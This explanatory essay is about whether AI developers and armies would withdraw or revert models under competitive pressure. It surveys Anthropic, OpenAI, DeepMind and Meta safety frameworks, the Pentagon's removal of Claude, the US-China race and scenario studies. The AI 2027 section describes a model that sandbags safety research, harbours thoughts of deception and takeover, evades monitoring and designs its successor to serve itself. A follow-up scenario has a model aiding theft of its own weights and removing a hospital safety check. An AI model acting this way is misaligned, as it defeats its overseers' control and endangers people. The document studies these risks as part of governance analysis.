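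If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it would first look for quicker measures that gave the same assurance. One such measure was to switch to a less capable model for a particular subject, much as Fable 5's classifier later did. Among measures that were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed the least for customers. If none was adequate, it promised to "de-deploy the model and replace it" with one below the threshold. The withdrawn model could return once its safeguards were ready. If the missing safeguards were against theft, Anthropic would delete the model's parameters.

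Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, contains the same general promise to reduce the risk promptly while safeguards are missing, and the changelog lists no change to the replacement clause in the next two updates.

The clause covered only weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic was still studying cyberattacks and had set no threshold for them, so the ability that led to the recall of Fable 5 would not have triggered the clause. Flattery and exceeding authorization, the faults behind two of OpenAI's decisions, would not have triggered it either. Anthropic could also have kept training stronger models after withdrawing one from customers, as long as it could protect the parameters from theft.

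The promise would also have become harder to keep over time, because the fallback model had to be below the threshold. Anthropic began applying the stronger safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. If those safeguards had failed in February 2026, going back one version would not have been enough. Anthropic would probably have had to fall back on one of its small models or a flagship at least nine months old.

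A footnote made an exception for competition. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Lowering the requirement would also have cancelled the promise to withdraw a model, because that promise applied only to models that lacked the required safeguards.

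*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how this exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader footnote in October 2024.

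### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no promise to replace a model. Anthropic also removed a promise to hold drills for emergencies, including those that would require it to restrict access to a model. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals did. It turned most of the stricter measures for more dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

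An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment. They concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if its precautions fall short of its competitors', but only if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety.

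In these situations, the relative loss should be small because rivals are either far behind or taking similar care. Anthropic is apparently willing to accept an absolute loss but not to commit to a large relative one. We would expect this from the two-firm game, although a company that just wanted more freedom might choose the same wording.

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

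In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". However, Anthropic had put the existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and it dropped the old promise because of losses it expected but had not suffered.

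GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it could mean costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise to withdraw a model is of little use if it makes the developer reluctant to conclude that the condition has been met. Two of Anthropic's decisions are consistent with the argument GovAI reports. In May 2025, when stronger safeguards were ready, it applied them to Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating research, while admitting that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised.

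On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debated whether promises of this kind were ever meant to hold regardless of what rivals did. The footnote shows that those in version 2.2 were not, but version 3.0 still changed the default. Anthropic previously had to replace an inadequately protected model unless it invoked the exception and said so. It may now keep the model in use, and has to hold back only in the situations that the appendix describes.

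Anthropic has since softened this a little. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, it made clear that it was free to pause in other circumstances too. By version 3.4 (2026), from July, it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the appendix did not require it. Rivals can't count on such a pause, so the wording gives them little reason to hold back in return.

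### OpenAI's exception and the rewriting of its framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, added a clause that lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer builds or releases a model with a dangerous level of capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. For example, if OpenAI found that a model's protections against biological misuse were inadequate, it might keep selling the model because a rival offered an equally capable one with weaker protections.

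OpenAI must meet fairly demanding conditions before it relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The least careful developer's safeguards therefore determine how far OpenAI may relax its own.

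In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring, now required for OpenAI's most capable training runs, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need. OpenAI accepted this alignment tax without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

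In November OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal deployment and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This makes a model easier to stop quickly, but a developer must still decide whether it can accept the competitive disadvantage of doing so. It is unclear whether the competitor clause will remain after the rewriting.

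OpenAI evidently still expects to lose ground if it acts alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage and called for rules that several developers would adopt together.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and models already in use

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

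In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower exception, which allows weaker security against theft of a model's parameters if the model can do nothing meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's critical threshold depends on what other models can do, because a model reaches it only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two developers have equally dangerous models, neither model meets this test, even if withdrawing both would remove the danger. A model could also drop below the threshold because a rival had developed an equally dangerous one, without becoming any safer itself. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

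Microsoft compares its models with the tools already available, including open-weight models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a dangerous one permanently lowers the standard of comparison.

Some of these clauses could determine whether a developer withdraws a model that customers already have, while others mainly concern what it builds or releases next.

| Framework | How rivals affect it | Models already in use |
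|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | May lower required safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Covered: the alternative is replacement |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Promises delay only with a clear lead or careful rivals | Delay mainly suits new models; regular reports cover old ones |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | May lower safeguards in an area where a rival lacks comparable ones | Probably covered: the clause applies to a whole area |
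| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | May accept weaker security if similar public models have it | Clause makes no distinction |
| Meta, February 2025 | Threshold depends on what other models make possible | Definition makes no distinction |

Anthropic no longer promises to withdraw models already in use. Instead, every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on all the models it offers to the public, saying whether their benefits justify their risks. It can defend keeping a model by arguing in the report that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, but it must then compare its own models and safeguards with theirs and discuss the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the report.

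### Does it help if only one developer goes back?

The argument for all these exceptions is that one developer's restraint may achieve little. Suppose five developers sell models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. If one of them reverts to a weaker model, the terrorist can use a competitor's. The developer then loses business, and perhaps some of its influence over how the industry develops, without making the world safer.

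Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but argue that a developer would struggle to establish that it is true. The developer would have to know that the rival's model was as capable, but developers struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. It would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker, but rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. A developer under competitive pressure may be inclined to misjudge both in its own favour. For the claim to hold, the terrorist would also have to know which model was unprotected, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing by combining two models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to be met.

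The defence is weaker still for dangers that come from the models themselves. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, and a second such model could double the risk. With five such models and independent risks, the chance that at least one escapes is 4.9 per cent. If only one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent, about a fifth lower. The reduction is smaller if the models share the same faults.

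Ordinary accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people who use a risky model. So if only one company reverts to a less capable model, it prevents some of these accidents unless all its customers move to an equally risky rival.

Even where the defence is correct, every developer can use it at the same time. In the terrorist example, each of the five developers can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, so all five models stay on sale, although withdrawing all of them would remove the danger. Anthropic's argument about safety research has the same weakness, because any developer may believe that the world needs it to stay ahead of the others.

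Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then fall. One careless developer could cause the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or the risk could build up through many small decisions. As a hypothetical example of the second, suppose developers consider any increase of up to a tenth in the industry's total risk too small to matter. Ten successive increases of a tenth would raise the total to 2.6 times its starting level, because each developer measures its own increase from a level the others have already raised.

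A fixed point of comparison would prevent this. Williams and colleagues mention the models available in 2023 as one possible baseline, and Anthropic now uses something similar in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, the test is whether a team with the model could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change that threshold, although Anthropic may still consider rivals when it decides how to respond to a model that has passed it.

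The law may also limit the defence. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A developer would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm if it had recognized the danger, adopted safeguards and then weakened them because a rival had none.

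## Armed forces and states: the case where relative position matters most

Reverting to an older model may leave an armed force weaker than its opponent when fighting starts. If it loses the war, it may be unable to recover, whereas a developer that loses customers by reverting can try to win them back.

### Why an army may lose more by going back alone

An army wants a model largely for the advantage it gives over an opponent. In the extreme case, only the difference between the two sides counts. Suppose a new model adds 10 units of fighting strength and an older one adds 8, and V for each side is its own strength minus the other's. V is 0 whether both sides use new models or both use old ones, so the absolute loss is zero. A side that goes back alone has a V of −2, so its relative loss is the whole gap between the models. Two such armies should be willing to go back together for any gain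 in safety, but neither should go back alone unless the gain is worth more than 2.

Armed forces also use AI for paperwork and planning, much as firms do. Reverting to a less capable model makes them worse at that work, whatever AI the enemy uses.

Secrecy makes the relative loss harder to judge. A firm can look up a competitor's model in a public index and try it for the price of a subscription. An army can do the same with models on public sale, but it can't easily find out which version an opponent has connected to its targeting software. Cautious planners will assume that the opponent has a capable model. They also have no simple way to check an opponent's claim that it has reverted to a less capable version.

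The risk an army takes by reverting to an older model depends heavily on whether it is at war. Suppose the older model would cut a country's chance of winning a war from 50 to 45 per cent, and the country needs two months to repair the newer one. If the chance of war breaking out is 1 per cent a month, reverting for those two months adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the probability that the country fights and loses. If a war is already under way and those two months will decide it, reverting adds 5 points. These numbers are invented, but an army can probably revert briefly in peacetime without much added risk. But it is likely to discover many of a model's faults in wartime, when it uses the model most.

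The calculation leaves out deterrence. An opponent that learns of the reversion may see a chance to attack, so the army has a reason to hide it. But if the army hides it, the opponent can't respond by reverting too.

However, a faulty military model can hurt the side that uses it, for example by misidentifying targets and directing fire at that side's own troops. The safety gain from reverting may therefore also be large, and much of it goes to the army that reverts.

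### The order to field new models within 30 days

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, weighed these risks in general terms in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the terms used earlier, he assumed that S is smaller than A + R for most such decisions, before anyone knew what the fault would be or how good the opponent's models were.

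Hegseth also wrote that the department could not work with models that are "months or years old". He directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

The order concerns the ability to field the newest model, so a unit could keep last year's version as a fallback without disobeying it. But the order leaves little time for any version to build up a track record. At the pace of releases in mid-2026, a model that reached the troops 30 days after release would be replaced as the main model about two months later.

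Other parts of the memorandum make a fallback harder to maintain. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants the department to fund or drop AI capabilities based mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. A fallback model would do badly on these measures, because nobody uses it until the newer model fails.

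Hegseth requires programme managers to insist on modular systems, in which another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. His purpose is to install new models quickly, but the requirement would also make reverting easier, because a system that can accept a new model can probably accept an earlier one.

In September, practice still lagged behind the memorandum. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and says he or she gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let the official build agents or connect AI to an inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it is much larger than the gain Merali found from a year of progress in models, which cut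 the time for an office task by about 8 per cent. For a user like this, the choice of version matters far less than what the department allows the model to do.

### Removing Claude from the US military

In 2026, during a war, the department also had to give up Claude, which many of its staff preferred. This is an imperfect parallel to a reversion because the dispute was over terms of use rather than the model's behaviour, and the department replaced Claude with other companies' current models.

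The US military had used Claude since 2024. Until shortly before March, Claude was the only AI system able to run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's memorandum had ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and the department rejected Anthropic's two exceptions.

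On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that governments normally reserve for companies from hostile countries. He gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders could request an exemption only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A similar exemption would suit a reversion to an older model, because it would let a force keep the newer model where giving it up would most weaken its position relative to its opponents.

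#### How long it took

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. The Pentagon also had to check that the replacements worked as the military expected, according to Defense One (2026).

In March, staff and contractors who considered Claude better than the alternatives were reluctant to give it up, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some delayed switching, while others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. A temporary reversion to an older model might well meet the same resistance, because users have little reason to adapt their work to a model they expect to drop.

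Accounts of the removal differ. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. He said everything on Maven, the department's main platform for organizing intelligence, had moved months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC the military was still using Claude in late September or early October for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped, more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over a month after his deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

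So the department kept using Claude in a war after calling the product a danger to national security. It may have valued Claude too highly to lose it at once, or it may have been unable to remove it faster. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would make an army slow to give up its newest model.

Going back to an older version of the same model should be quicker, because users would keep the same supplier and much the same software. But if the department has removed that version from the classified network to make room for newer ones, its staff may have to test and approve it again.

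#### What the department lost

Michael said the change had gone very well. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was responsible for the transition, so he had good reason to praise it. But he and the reluctant staff could both be right, because their remarks were several months apart and OpenAI had released better models in between.

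The department could give up Claude at a tolerable loss because other companies sold models of about the same quality. An army that distrusted every new model would have no such substitute. Michael concluded that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, because he worried that the supplier might fall behind its competitors. His lesson also applies to reversion, since a force with several suppliers can cope better if one of them has to withdraw a model.

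MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes the opposite view. In a court filing of 20 October, 17 former officials warned that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competes with China. They gave the example of Claude Mythos, whose cybersecurity capabilities still interested the department. If Mythos could do something that no rival's model could, the average quality of the replacements would do little to make up for losing it.

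#### What the courts made of a supplier's control

The courts disagreed about the designation. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in a case about wider restrictions arising from the same dispute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a different law, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law concerned what the company did, not why.

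This reasoning could discourage suppliers from promising to withdraw unsafe models. A company that keeps the right to replace a model also keeps the power to interrupt a military operation, even if its reasons are good. The case was about restrictions on use, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a withdrawal, but a cautious supplier might decide not to risk it. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover.

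Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposes this. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Politicians and developers often apply Hegseth's reasoning to whole countries. If the US government ordered every American developer to go back to an older model, they argue, the country would fall behind China in a technology that matters for both its army and its economy. (The government did force Anthropic's customers back to an older model in June 2026, but that order covered only one company.)

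*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many statements of this argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to hostile countries, though by 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds a similar attitude in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Scholars Abiri cites believe the wish to compete helped shape these rules. Each government can therefore point to the other as a reason not to restrain its own developers.

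According to Abiri, the argument assumes that a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri disputes all three, arguing in part that good regulation can help innovation. That reply to the second assumption does little to help a state considering reversion, because going back to an older model gives up capability immediately, however well the state designs the order.

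On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and its private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

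Abiri gives several reasons why leads don't last. Computing for AI has become much cheaper, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. US controls on chip exports have also pushed Chinese companies to get more out of weaker chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for about $6 million, though Abiri notes that the full development cost was probably much higher.

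Some of the narrowing on tests like MMLU was inevitable, because a leader close to full marks can't pull further ahead. But Epoch's scores for September 2026 also suggest a short lead, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 only about three months behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

A three-month lead is little to gain from accepting a serious danger, but it is also very easy to lose. Reverting from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would use up nearly all of it. Reverting to Opus 4.5, a lag of ten months, would leave Anthropic almost seven months behind Kimi K3. If the lead is as short as Abiri believes, a state that reverts alone can't rely on it for protection.

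But Abiri's evidence also suggests that a state could recover from a short reversion, provided that nothing decisive happened in the meantime. Cheap computing and published models would help American developers catch up again, just as they helped Chinese ones.

The main disagreement is over whether anything decisive could happen so quickly. Abiri concedes that racing might be rational if a year of superiority allowed a country to secure its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence, but doubts that it would. The removal of Claude somewhat supports this doubt, at least for ordinary military use. A department that needs seven months to replace one company's model will struggle to turn a three-month lead in published models into a battlefield advantage. If it could replace a model in 30 days, as Hegseth wants, short leads would matter more.

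### Japan and the gun

*Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, describes the best-known example of a state giving up a superior weapon. Portuguese travellers brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. By the end of the century, Perrin claimed, Japan had more guns than any European country. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled a united Japan from 1603, then gradually restricted gun-making to a few places under official control. Orders dwindled, and the sword was again the warrior's main weapon for more than two centuries. Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a society could give up a weapon and still prosper.

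Perrin gave several reasons for the change. Japan had a large warrior class that disliked seeing peasants with guns shoot down skilled swordsmen, and the sword had great symbolic and artistic value. Japan was also hard to invade, so it could defend itself without keeping up with foreign weapons.

That last reason matters most for the comparison with AI. The shoguns could impose the same restrictions on all the lords, so no lord had to fear that his neighbours were building up guns while he was not. No foreign power seriously threatened Japan for most of the period. The lords and the country therefore lost little relative strength by limiting guns, but the United States and China could not count on the same today.

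Historians have since disputed whether Japan gave up the gun. The shogunate never banned firearms outright, as Perrin acknowledged. The shogun and the lords kept stocks of them, and samurai went on studying gunnery. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell showed that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that damaged their crops. On this view, armies stopped using guns in battle mainly because a long peace meant there were hardly any battles, so Japan is not an example of a state that chose to face armed rivals with a weaker weapon.

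Even so, Japanese firearms changed little in those two centuries, while European and American ones improved greatly. When an American squadron arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, the shogunate judged that it could not win a fight and signed a treaty the following year. Japan then began buying and making modern guns as fast as it could.

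## Scenarios: reverting when models help build their successors

An AI developer that falls behind has to build its next model itself, whereas Japan could buy modern guns abroad when it needed them. Developers increasingly use their current models for this work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent running models as in-house programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A developer that goes back to an older model in its own research therefore also delays its next model.

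### The loss in research speed

Suppose that research goes m times as fast with the newest model as it would without AI, and n times as fast with the older one. In t months with the older model, the developer makes as much progress as it would have made in t × n/m months with the newest. It therefore loses

months of progress lost = t × (1 − n/m)

measured at its usual pace. If a rival two months behind keeps up that pace, it draws level after 2/(1 − n/m) months.

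| Speed with newest model (m) | Speed with older model (n) | Progress lost in four months | How long a two-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 months | 3.3 months |

The two research speeds affect the delay from reverting only through their ratio. A developer whose current and previous models multiply research speed by 15 and 12 loses the same 0.8 months as one whose models multiply it by 1.5 and 1.2. So faster research doesn't by itself lengthen the delay, but a larger proportional difference between versions does.

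The table assumes that the rival works as fast as the developer did before it reverted. A rival that is behind probably has a weaker model and works more slowly. If the developer's speed drops from 5 to 2 and the rival's is 3, the two-month lead lasts ten months instead of three. If the rival's speed is 2 or less, it doesn't catch up.

The loss is also smaller if part of a developer's progress doesn't depend on its researchers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the next few years, estimates that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the ordinary rate, and algorithms improve at 5 times the ordinary rate with the newer model and 2 times with the older one, overall progress is 3 times the ordinary rate with the newer model and 1.5 times with the older one. Four months with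 the older model then set the developer back 2 months instead of 2.4.

### The choice in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan drew on, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows two fictional AI developers, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

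The previous model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research, as if they had been putting effort into doing it badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and nobody has caught Agent-4 doing anything clearly wrong.

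In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3 to design a system that is more transparent, even if less capable. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and their rival DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

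In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to communicate, and brings in several dozen outside experts. They isolate copies of the model from different dates and question each about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, which finally convinces the leadership. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3 and other older models.

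OpenBrain uses these older models only until it has trained a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It builds Safer-1 on the initial training of Agent-2, which is two generations older than Agent-4. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain gets Agent-4 to help with the training, because research now moves too fast for people working alone. Using Agent-4 this way fits awkwardly with the shutdown, and it suggests that a developer that relies on a model for its research may need that same model to build the replacement.

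#### How OpenBrain loses its lead and regains it

Agent-4 multiplied the speed of AI research by 70, while Safer-1 multiplies it by barely 20. By the formula above, OpenBrain's research slows by 71 per cent, and a two-month lead would last 2.8 months against a rival working at the full 70. In *AI 2027*, the lead is gone by December, about two months after the vote, and OpenBrain spends one of those months training a model less capable than the one it already had.

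The US government then makes up for the weaker model by giving OpenBrain more computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, a new model that multiplies research speed by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40 per cent.

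OpenBrain can absorb the setback of reverting because somebody else gives it more computing power, like the subsidized leader in the model by Jensen and colleagues. The takeover also removes five domestic rivals that could have overtaken it while it reverted. The rivals cooperate because their leaders get a place in the merged project. Without that deal, the government might have spent months in court while DeepCent pulled ahead.

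DeepCent doesn't follow OpenBrain's example. It suspects its own model has the same fault, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It settles for a quick remedy that hardly reduces performance, and its next model is completely misaligned. As in the two-firm game, the evidence one side publishes may worry the other, but not enough to make it revert.

#### What a scenario can tell us

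A scenario shows what its writers find plausible, not how often it would happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain keeps Agent-4, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. In that ending, Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own ends, and humans lose control. The team then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They found it harder to write because they needed a good outcome from a bad situation. OpenBrain recovers partly because the ending required it, so its recovery is weak evidence that a real developer could regain its lead.

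The dates are also early by the authors' own estimates. The scenario follows roughly the single most likely course of events, but their median forecasts for AGI were somewhat later. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, although they think OpenBrain is right to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would not arrive until 2040.

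### When domestic rivals are a month behind

In *AI 2027*, no other American company is close enough to OpenBrain to benefit from its caution. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, puts two American developers, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain.

In one scenario, NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company takes the model off the market at once and raises the share of its computing that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. But OpenBrain's lead is growing, and NeuroMorph is much less willing to lose research time than sales, so it soon gives its researchers a retrained version, even though it can't rule out that the fault has merely become harder to see.

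Elaris at first trains its model to reason in readable text, which makes misbehaviour easier to catch. It has more computing power than its rivals but still falls behind OpenBrain, because reasoning in text is less efficient. It switches to reasoning that people can't read once NeuroMorph's research helps it avoid the bad behaviour it had seen before.

When tests conclude that OpenBrain's Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, the President orders the company to shut it down. Within weeks the United States is behind China for the first time. The shutdown is only part of the reason, because Agent-4 has also secretly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and DeepCent's own model has learned from that copy.

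The government can't revert to Agent-3, because tests suggest that it may have the same fault. Instead, it sells most of OpenBrain's computing to Elaris, whose current model looks more trustworthy. This sets a country with several leading developers back less than returning to an older generation would, since a rival's current model may be nearly as good as the one it gives up. OpenBrain loses far more than it would by reverting, because it gives up its computing as well as its model. A developer that expected this would have a strong reason to withhold evidence against its own model.

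### Tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises, in which people play developers, governments and the AI itself. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes Adler's experience of playing the AI in one of them. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which his character became more capable. He began by rolling dice, which the group uses because it thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as intended. The share of such games that end well depends partly on the odds the organizers choose, so it can't serve as a forecast.

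Academics have run another game, Intelligence Rising, since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that six years of play support the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. That fits the theory, but the players may have expected a race before they started playing. To measure the effect of competition, the organizers would have to run the same game many times with and without a rival and compare how often players gave up their newest model.

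The research institute RAND has studied how the government might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers and recommended a response to an AI emergency. Such advisers would probably worry more about national rivalry and less about lost customers than a company's board would.

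### How much models sped up research in 2026

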